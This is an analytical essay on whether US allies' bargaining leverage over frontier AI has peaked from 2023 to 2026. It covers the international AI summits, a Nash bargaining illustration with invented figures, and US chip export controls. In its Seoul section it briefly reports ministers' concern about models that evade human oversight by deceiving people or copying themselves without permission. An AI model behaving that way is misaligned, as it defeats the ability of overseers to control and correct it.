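# Has Allied Bargaining Leverage over Frontier AI Already Peaked? The Evidence from 2023 to 2026

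## What leverage over frontier AI means and how a peak would show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies in the United States and China do most of this work. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the members of the European Union are US allies with no company at the frontier, so someone in America usually has to agree to supply the best systems before their banks, hospitals or cyber-defence agencies can use them. Since the first international AI summit in 2023, these allied governments have sought supply on good terms and some say over how developers test and restrict their models. Several analysts think the allies' bargaining position is weakening and little time remains to use it. Others think the allies still have considerable leverage and have barely tried to use it.

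Policy writers call such countries middle powers, a term that scholars of international relations still dispute. In a 2025 essay, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used it for "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) rejects economic advancement as the test, because countries such as Kenya and Nigeria are also drafting demanding rules for developers. It instead defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have enough market, regional or regulatory weight to affect how companies deploy their models. Together, these definitions make a middle power an advanced or influential state, other than the US and China, that hosts no leading frontier AI developer. France and Canada are borderline cases.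 Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train their own general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither has reached the 10^26 computing operations at which California's frontier AI law applies.

### Who bargains, and over what

Allied governments deal with two American counterparts whose interests differ. The US government can impose export controls, which require a licence to provide a product, technology or service to foreigners, and it can tie AI to anything else it wants from an ally. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI want customers, electricity and sites for data centres. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht advised allies to deal with the companies first. A developer that has paid for a data centre in an allied country, and has promised that country the same models as the American market, has a contract to protect and a reason to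 lobby Washington on the country's behalf. He expected this to work for ordinary commercial access, but thought shared security standards would matter more for restricted models that Washington treats as a security matter.

Allies want access to models most. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), separates three risks for buyers: rising prices, a supplier that throttles deliveries when computing power is short, and an outright cut-off. Buyers can handle price rises by keeping several suppliers. Throttling is harder to guard against, because no country can stockpile AI use as it stockpiles oil, and Leicht offers only partial remedies for a cut-off. Allies also want chips to run models at home or train their own, early access so that governments can test models before public release, and influence over the safety rules that developers follow. Their own laws give them little basis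 for this influence. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they catalogued across twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

### The closing-window claim

In a 2025 essay, Leicht advised middle powers to find the sectors that stand between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to trade on them early, because "the negotiation terms will get worse as AI gets bigger". By April 2026 he thought the window to act might last "low single-digit years rather than decades", in the words of the podcast High Variance. This was a rough judgement, not a calculated forecast. Two months later he told 80,000 Hours that "things are going a lot faster than I thought". He had expected another year to set up deals.

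*Cut Off* (Leicht, May 2026) gives three causes of scarce access to frontier models, each reinforcing the others. Developers hold back models that could help attackers, or that rivals could imitate by training on their outputs. Computing power is short. And once the US government has a formal part in deciding who gets a model, it will be tempted to use that power for other ends. This scarcity removes the leverage a large customer usually has. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, so it sells to everyone, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else. An ally that is merely an "interested buyer" therefore has little leverage.

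The American lead reinforces itself. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Leicht describes capable models helping to make better ones, and revenue buying the computing power that brings in more revenue. He also thinks the assets that allies bargain with could lose their value: "Equipment-making can become obsolete; bottlenecks can be blown open." Tom Reed, who conducted the June interview, drew the same point from it, that America has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut allies out. Leicht estimates the cost of delay only for the most ambitious option, a frontier model built jointly by allied democracies. He guessed that it would cost $500 billion over four years if they began at once, and at least $100 billion more if they waited six months.

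Forethought, a research group, reaches a similar conclusion from a more extreme premise. It expects US companies to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and fears that the US will then no longer need its allies' support. It wants allies to press for AI systems that would refuse to help the US crush them, and warns that the longer they wait, "the less leverage they will have".

Both arguments depend on the frontier premium, the advantage that the best restricted systems keep over cheap alternatives. The main alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. If the premium is small, a cut-off does little damage. Leicht accepts that its size is uncertain. His 2025 essay also contains a counterargument. He wrote that AI is a force multiplier, and that a US in a close race with China would want to apply its models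 in German and Japanese factories. On that view, stronger AI makes allied industry more valuable to Washington, at least until the US can build the equivalent at home.

*Middle power AI agency* (September 2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is closer to this second view. It holds that "the window remains open", but calls delay especially dangerous because the alternatives take so long to build. The two camps disagree mostly about how soon the US can manage without what allies supply, and how soon allies can find a tolerable substitute for what the US supplies.

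### Leverage as a matter of fallbacks

Leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something without a deal. It depends directly on each side's fallback, which is what that side has if the talks fail, and only indirectly on wealth and size. An ally might fall back on an open-weight model or on a weaker supplier such as Mistral, which Leicht suggests European allies could jointly keep alive for this purpose. Forethought thinks that China is the only alternative that makes sense, and that allies without a credible alternative are supplicants. The American fallback is whatever the US can do without the ally, such as building the data centres at home, selling scarce capacity to domestic customers, or finding or making the chip tools elsewhere.

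A simple version of the bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 makes this exact. Suppose that a deal has some total value, that neither side will accept less than its fallback, and that the two split equally whatever remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total. Call the American side, government and companies together, the leader. Then:

ally's payoff = ally's fallback + ½ × (total value − ally's fallback − leader's fallback)

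The figures below are invented and serve only to illustrate the formula.

| Illustrative case | Total value | Ally's fallback | Leader's fallback | Left to split | Ally gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early deal | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Later deal, ally more dependent | 100 | 15 | 60 | 25 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| Later deal, good open-weight models | 100 | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

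In the early deal, the two fallbacks account for 70 of the 100 points, the sides split the other 30 equally, and the ally ends with 30 + 15 = 45. If the ally then comes to rely on American models while the leader learns to do without the ally, the ally gets only 27.5 from the same deal. Good open-weight models raise that to 37.5, even though the leader's fallback has not changed. The formula for the ally's share simplifies to half of (total value + ally's fallback − leader's fallback). Each point the ally adds to its fallback therefore raises its share by half a point, whether or not it ever uses the fallback, and each point the leader adds to its own fallback lowers the ally's share by the same amount.

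In the case with open-weight models, the deal adds only 5 to what the parties could get separately, so nearly all of the ally's 37.5 comes from its fallback. If that fallback rose above 40, the two sides' fallbacks would total more than 100 and neither would have any reason to sign, so a failed negotiation can be a sign of allied strength.

The total could also grow beyond 100 if AI keeps becoming more useful. If the total is 200 and the fallbacks are 30 and 120, the ally gets 55. That is more than the 45 it had in the early deal, but its share has fallen from nearly half to just over a quarter. Leicht worries mainly about this relative decline. He grants that countries outside the frontier could keep getting richer in absolute terms while losing any influence over those at the centre.

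### Signs of a peak, and signs against one

Governments don't publish their fallbacks, and may not know them. Anyone asking whether allied leverage has peaked has to work from events. Four kinds would suggest that it has:

- An ally makes the same request twice and gets worse terms the second time. This is the cleanest evidence, because the request stays fixed and only the price moves, but governments seldom ask for exactly the same thing twice.
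- Washington or a developer withdraws access that an ally already had, and offers nothing in return.
- Concessions flow one way. The ally invests, hosts or changes its laws, and the American side promises nothing that it would find costly to break.
- American companies replace an allied input, such as a chipmaking tool or a type of memory, with one from home. This raises the leader's fallback directly, and may happen well before any deal gets worse.

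Three others would count against a peak:

- Washington reverses a restriction because allies pushed for it. Cause matters here as much as outcome. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Washington lifted the controls by the end of the month, but the Commerce Department kept the power to pull access back, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).
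- Substitutes get better, so that an American refusal costs an ally less.
- The US comes to depend on allies for something new, for instance data centres abroad that American companies have paid for and cannot easily move.

### Three ways to misread them

A government can have leverage without using it. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), high-bandwidth memory and other goods on which the American AI industry depends. Brookings describes this dependence but advises that "those positions should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because threats would provoke the confrontation that allies want to avoid. Forethought proposes that allies threaten to sell chips and chip equipment to China instead of the US, but concedes that politicians are currently far from willing to discuss this. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), which is studying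 how middle powers fit into the AI supply chain, holds that a country's leverage can far exceed its conventional diplomatic weight. If so, a run of poor deals might reflect allied caution more than allied weakness. This explanation becomes less convincing over time, though, because if Washington is sure that an ally will never withhold anything, it can refuse the ally without consequence, and the ally gets the same terms as a country with no leverage.

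An ally may also accept a bad AI deal for reasons that have little to do with AI. Allies rely on the US for defence, intelligence and export markets, and Washington can use any of these as pressure in AI negotiations. Leicht, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called this horizontal escalation and said the US might answer an AI dispute with tariffs on unrelated goods or by withholding intelligence. He gave the example of a technology agreement with Britain that ran into trouble after American negotiators brought up food safety standards in December 2025. In the formula, such a threat lowers the value of the ally's fallback, even though nobody's need for chips or models has changed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints (places where so few suppliers exist that one can hold up everyone else), cites work by Clayton and colleagues that models how a dominant state coordinates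 threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions.

The same linkage can make an ally look stronger than it is. Leicht thinks a country with American military bases or key exports might get stable access to models without building large data centres, and an outsider could easily mistake that access for strength in AI. Comparing allies helps somewhat. If two allies have similar AI assets but differ in how much they rely on American protection, that difference probably explains any gap in their terms. These comparisons will stay rough because there are few allies and fewer deals.

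Timing also makes a peak hard to identify. Only a later decline can show that leverage has peaked, and one bad year may be only a dip. Leicht's benchmark for a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, so an offer an ally makes in late 2026 may not change anyone's dependence until 2028. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) faces the same difficulty with the related question of how long governments will be able to restrain AI development at all. He concludes that it may be impossible to know when a "point of no return" arrives, and recommends acting early while the downsides are relatively small.

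Barnett also sorts the ways of losing that ability by how hard each would be to undo, which is useful for judging bargaining leverage too. Washington can lift an order within weeks of issuing it, but a foreign supplier will find it much harder to win back American factories that have learned to do without its product. One replaced input is therefore better evidence of lasting decline than several suspended permissions.

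## What the AI summits secured, 2023 to 2026

Allied governments first sought a say over frontier AI at four international summits, beginning in Britain in November 2023 and reaching New Delhi in February 2026. None of the summits placed a binding obligation on any government or company. The voluntary commitments that governments and companies made varied a good deal between summits, and the most demanding came early.

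### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government wanted other countries to accept that the most capable models carry serious risks, and to begin a regular process for addressing them together. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. Russia was notably absent. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, whether intentional or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

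The countries committed to little action on these risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of them and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no penalties and no deadlines, apart from a plan to meet again in 2024.

Companies and a smaller group of governments went further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the governments committed to develop their own testing of models "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science, which has lasted better than most summit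 products, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The harder proposals went onto a list for the next summits in South Korea and France. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, or having governments test models early in training as well as around release.

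### How Britain got early access

Unlike other allies, Britain left Bletchley with a government institute for testing frontier models, the first of its kind, and a promise from the companies present to let it test their models before release. This AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force that Sunak had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The companies' promise built on an earlier one that Sunak had announced at London Tech Week in June 2023, under which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

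The chair's summary does not specify how long before release the institute would see a model or how thoroughly it could test it, and it sets no consequence for developers that refuse access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not provided pre-release access. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them.

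Britain seems to have had little leverage in securing this. A company that turned it down would have lost very little, because Britain had no law under which it could demand a model and was in no hurry to pass one. Britain did offer some reasons to cooperate. Its institute was hiring people who could find dangerous capabilities that a company might miss, and companies may have preferred working with a competent tester to the regulation some participants were already proposing.

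The companies had also made similar voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including outside testing before release. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the US government. With these commitments and requirements already in place at home, the companies could let a friendly government run some tests too with little extra burden. The US government, which was setting up its own institute, supported this.

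Goodwill therefore explains the promise better than leverage does. This weakens the case that allied leverage peaked in 2023, since Britain seems to have asked for something the American side was happy to give. The promise offered little protection in September 2026, when Britain lost early access before regaining it in October. The institute has proved more durable. A government that employs skilled testers has something developers and other governments want, and it keeps those testers when the politics change.

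### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Only the EU and ten countries, including the US, Japan, Canada, France and Germany, signed the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign the ministers' statement.

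The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley declaration does, although it drops the word "catastrophic". Ministers recognised that "severe" risks could come from models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and academics to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government called this a first step towards global standards for specific AI risks.

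Companies made their most demanding promises of the whole series at Seoul. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from the US, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to:

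- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit;
- set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and check how close its models come to them;
- decide in advance what it would do if a model crossed a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

These commitments adopted softened versions of two ideas postponed at Bletchley. Developers would hold back a model they could not make safe, and would assess risks during training where appropriate. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

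Under the commitments, companies may keep sensitive details out of their public reports but should still share them with trusted actors such as their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google signed the commitments, so its home government is in Washington. A company may also share these details with Britain or Japan, but the commitments give neither country any claim to them, even though both governments signed the leaders' declaration at the same summit.

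The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, just before or during the Paris meeting, while xAI produced only a draft. More organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Leaders at Seoul had also said they aimed to link their safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Paris statement did not include the governments' own thresholds.

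### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-chair, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to include public-interest AI, jobs, energy and the gap between rich and poor countries. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the summit. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement. The signatories included China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany, but not the US or Britain.

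The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of control or thresholds. It commends Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The passage on safety names only one risk that signatories promised to keep addressing, the risk to "information integrity". The new initiatives were a platform to fund and support public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories for its effects on work. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the United Nations.

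The two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons. Washington objected to the direction of the whole exercise. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), traces the American position to Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, in which he called for more attention to AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation as excessive. The British government complained that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

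Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a brief that put more weight on innovation and national security.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it wanted to focus on how AI is used. The summit's working groups covered skills, access to computing power, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, along with safe and trusted AI. About 600,000 people attended. The US and Britain came back to endorse the declaration, and China and Russia endorsed it too. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Singh and colleagues count 92 countries.

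Those governments committed to almost nothing. They "take note of" or "recognize" a series of platforms, guidelines and playbooks, nearly all of which the text describes as voluntary or non-binding. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of deepening their understanding of the subject. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. The working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools for developing countries. The declaration includes what appears to be the same project under the name "Trusted AI Commons".

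Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, voluntarily committed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the usage statistics are due by the next summit, and companies should report progress through existing channels such as the framework set up under the G7's Hiroshima process. These commitments may well be useful to a labour ministry or to speakers of a neglected language, but they don't let any government see a dangerous model earlier.

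| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 92 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Catastrophic risk named? | Yes | "Severe" risks, with examples | No | No |
| Company commitments | Support for independent testing before release | 16 firms: safety frameworks, thresholds, no deployment if risks stay too high | None in the statement | 13 firms: usage statistics, tests in more languages |
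| US signature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow-up body | Expert group for the science report | Planned network of safety institutes | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Voluntary platforms only |
| Anything binding? | No | No | No | No |

### Did ambitions shrink?

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. The count is crude, since it seems to include the adjective "safe" and one of the six Paris references is the name of the Bletchley summit. The company promises are better evidence, and they also weakened. In 2024 companies conditionally promised to withhold dangerous models, and in 2026 they promised usage statistics. Ambitions on frontier safety did shrink, but only after Seoul.

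The change of US administration in January 2025 only partly explains the retreat, which was also a choice by host countries that were themselves middle powers. The change best explains the outcome in New Delhi, where the American delegation endorsed the declaration but stated its strong disagreement with any mechanism for global governance of AI. It is a weaker explanation for Paris, where the US did not sign the statement even though it left out catastrophic risk, an omission the drafters may have hoped would secure an American signature. The hosts also had their own reasons for their priorities. France preferred investment and public-interest AI to a discussion of thresholds, and India preferred access and adoption.

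Wider participation accounts for some of the rest. A text that must satisfy 92 countries, including the US, China, Russia and Iran, will probably be vaguer than one that must satisfy eleven signatories who mostly agree already. India had also brought in many governments for which the cost of computing power is a more pressing problem than a model that evades oversight. But wider participation can't be the full explanation, because 28 countries, including China, had agreed at Bletchley to a text that named catastrophic harm.

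Britain declined to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that it did too little about national security, yet it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was hardly an improvement on that point. At all four summits, Britain made the same choice as the US about whether to sign. Four cases can't establish a motive, but the pattern is what one would expect of an ally that puts alignment with Washington above the wording of a declaration.

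These outcomes provide little evidence about allied leverage, because the summits hardly tested it. No ally made chip equipment, market access or sites for data centres conditional on a safety clause, and signing a voluntary text committed the United States to nothing. The United States conceded little in either 2023 or 2026, and the main difference between the two years was how much of the allied agenda it already shared.

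Harder bargaining took place outside the AI summits, sometimes in the same city. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led semiconductor supply chain alliance that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel (Fortune, 2026). Allied leaders discussed access to restricted models at the G7 meeting in Evian in June 2026.

At Seoul, governments planned to set shared risk thresholds, but the plan had been dropped from the text by Paris. This is the closest the summits come to a repeated request that got a worse answer the second time. However, a French-led drafting process left the plan out, and allies had never attached any consequence to refusing the request. The summits are good evidence that allies relied on American goodwill in 2023 and 2024 and had less of it afterwards, but they are weak evidence that allied leverage fell, because they give no sign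 that it was ever high.

### The UN dialogue, Geneva and the British G20 plan

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026. All member states can use it to discuss AI rules and compare practice, but it has no power to bind them or any company. For allies, it is a wider but weaker forum than the summits. Singh and colleagues judge that the countries leading in AI have little interest in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

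Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest it should open talks on an international scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models on behalf of countries that can't afford to do it themselves. Such a body would give middle powers some of the ability to test models that Britain built for itself in 2023, provided developers gave it access to their models.

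Some allies have started to organise without Washington. According to *Burnham*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI in September 2026, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. In October Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists shared information on frontier risks, best practices in evaluation and work on technical standards. The two governments are only exploring coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

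Britain has the most ambitious plan. In 2027 it will hold the presidency of the G20, whose members include the US, China, Russia and the EU. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek a common set of global principles and standards. The Danish newspaper B.T. quoted him in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) as saying that these should secure the transparency and access needed to prepare for AI's risks, so access was part of the British request from the beginning.

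Burnham filled in the plan on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
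- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the US hands over the presidency. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) is a transcript of a parliamentary hearing by the MP Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham. In the hearing, Burnham credited Sunak with founding "a global asset" and said that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. That would go well beyond the 2023 promise of testing before release. Burnham also said that some people in the leading laboratories now want governments to intervene.

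The plan has no agreed text yet. On 27 November the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament, in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, that full G20 priorities would follow the Miami summit. The larger difficulty is the White House, which still opposed global governance of AI in October, according to EconoTimes's *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Burnham has tried to narrow the disagreement by calling the four principles "guardrails", and told the hearing that the word was President Trump's. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the US and China on board.

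Britain enters these talks with more expertise than it had at Bletchley and a more demanding request, but with few alternatives if the US declines the compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Britain will therefore have no such law to apply if the US declines, and American negotiators know this before the talks begin.

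## Chip export rules, from joint controls to ranked allies, 2023 to May 2025

Allies had more at stake in American export controls than in any summit text, because the controls determine who can buy AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2023 Washington needed two allies to restrict their own sales to China. Two years later it wrote a rule that gave some allies better access to American chips than others.

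### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment controls would have achieved little if Chinese chipmakers could buy similar machines elsewhere. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It also dominates the market for older immersion lithography machines, where its main rival is Nikon of Japan. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms compete with American suppliers in etching, coating and cleaning equipment.

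The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. Each ally then wrote its own rules, neither of which named China:

- Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment on 23 July 2023, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and regions.
- The Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some deposition equipment on 1 September 2023. It had already kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export.

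Neither government announced receiving anything in return. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, justified the controls to parliament on national security grounds. The clearest benefit came in December 2024, when Washington exempted both countries from a new rule that extended American controls to chip-making tools made abroad.

The US could also have done some of this without its allies. Many ASML machines contain American parts, which can bring them under US export law. In October 2023 the US used that law to restrict some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. The US therefore depended less on Dutch cooperation than ASML's monopoly would suggest.

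Neither ally is publicly known to have asked for anything concerning AI. They had little to ask for in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and Dutch and Japanese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. By the time the allies had reason to want guarantees, their controls were already in force, and they could use those controls as leverage again only by threatening to relax them.

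### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rules on the grounds that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries.

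| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No national cap | Allowed under security conditions |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including 17 EU members, Switzerland, Israel and India | Licences up to a national cap, then refusal | Refusal presumed |
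| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

In its fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House promised "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18 close allies, but the rule itself (BIS, 2025) set conditions. To buy without a licence, a company had to be both located and headquartered in one of these countries or the US. It also had to promise to get American permission before passing the chips to companies from other countries or renting them out to train the most advanced models for such companies. American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

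The framework also contained the first American export controls on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. They covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. BIS exempted open-weight models. If someone published an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less computing power than the best open one would also need no licence, according to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

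A hospital in Warsaw could still have used a controlled model over the internet, because the rule restricted copies of the weights, not remote use. But the controls applied even to weights that foreign companies produced on chips subject to US export controls. If Mistral had trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia chips, it would have needed a US licence to give a Polish company a copy, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

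### What the cap would have meant for Poland

BIS capped each middle-group country at 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The White House equated the cap with 50,000 advanced chips, or 15,800 units per chip.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Suppose that Poland had wanted to host one, and that the company buying the chips had no special American approval:

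100,000 chips × 15,800 = 1,580 million units

That is exactly twice the cap, so BIS would have licensed the first 50,000 chips and refused the rest. Poland could have doubled its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The gigafactory would then have used up Poland's entire allowance through 2027. Because the cap was on total performance, chips twice as fast would have used it up twice as quickly, leaving half the gigafactory empty even with the agreement. Germany would have faced no cap on the same facility.

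Buyers had ways around the cap. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. A Polish company approved by BIS could have built up to about 320,000 chips' worth of capacity by 2027 without any of it counting towards the national cap. The company would have had to remove certain Chinese equipment and report its chip inventory and customer list to BIS twice a year. The guidelines also made approval depend on an agreement between the two governments, and BIS could withdraw approval if either government ended the agreement.

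An approved American cloud company could have placed up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in Poland. Poland could therefore still have hosted large data centres despite the cap, but building them would have depended on an American company or an agreement with the American government. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht interprets the framework as an attempt to win allegiance through export conditions.

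### The allies' objections

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest. Poland, which had just taken over the presidency of the EU Council, protested too, and Switzerland sought talks with Washington.

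The rule was a particular problem for the EU because the EU is a single market. The rule ranked ten members as close allies and put the other 17 in the middle group, so a German company would have needed American permission to pass its chips on to a Polish one. The White House said it chose the 18 close allies for their protection of technology and their alignment with American interests. It also said it had consulted allies over the previous ten months, but Poland was evidently still dissatisfied.

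None of these governments publicly threatened to withhold anything. The grouping made a joint threat less likely, whether or not BIS intended that. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, which supply the most important machines, parts and chips, were all in the close-ally group, so the Dutch government, for example, would have had to risk its own good terms to help Poland.

Companies also argued the middle group's case. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to change it, and named Poland, Switzerland and Israel among the friendly countries the rule would disadvantage. Leicht later advised allies to work through American companies in much this way, though these companies were also defending their own sales.

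### The rescission, and the law that survived it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), but for the time being issued only guidance on smuggling, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and Chinese chips. Older controls on chip exports to China stayed in place.

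The US lifted the caps and, on the same day, issued guidance on Chinese chips that made the allies' fallback worse. Huawei's Ascend chips were the most obvious alternative to Nvidia's. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that, under the guidance, using them anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The online version of the BIS announcement is milder and refers to "the risks of using" them, but either version would make a buyer such as a bank in Lisbon hesitate.

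BIS sent a draft of the promised replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft as requiring foreign companies to invest in return for chips, though an official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

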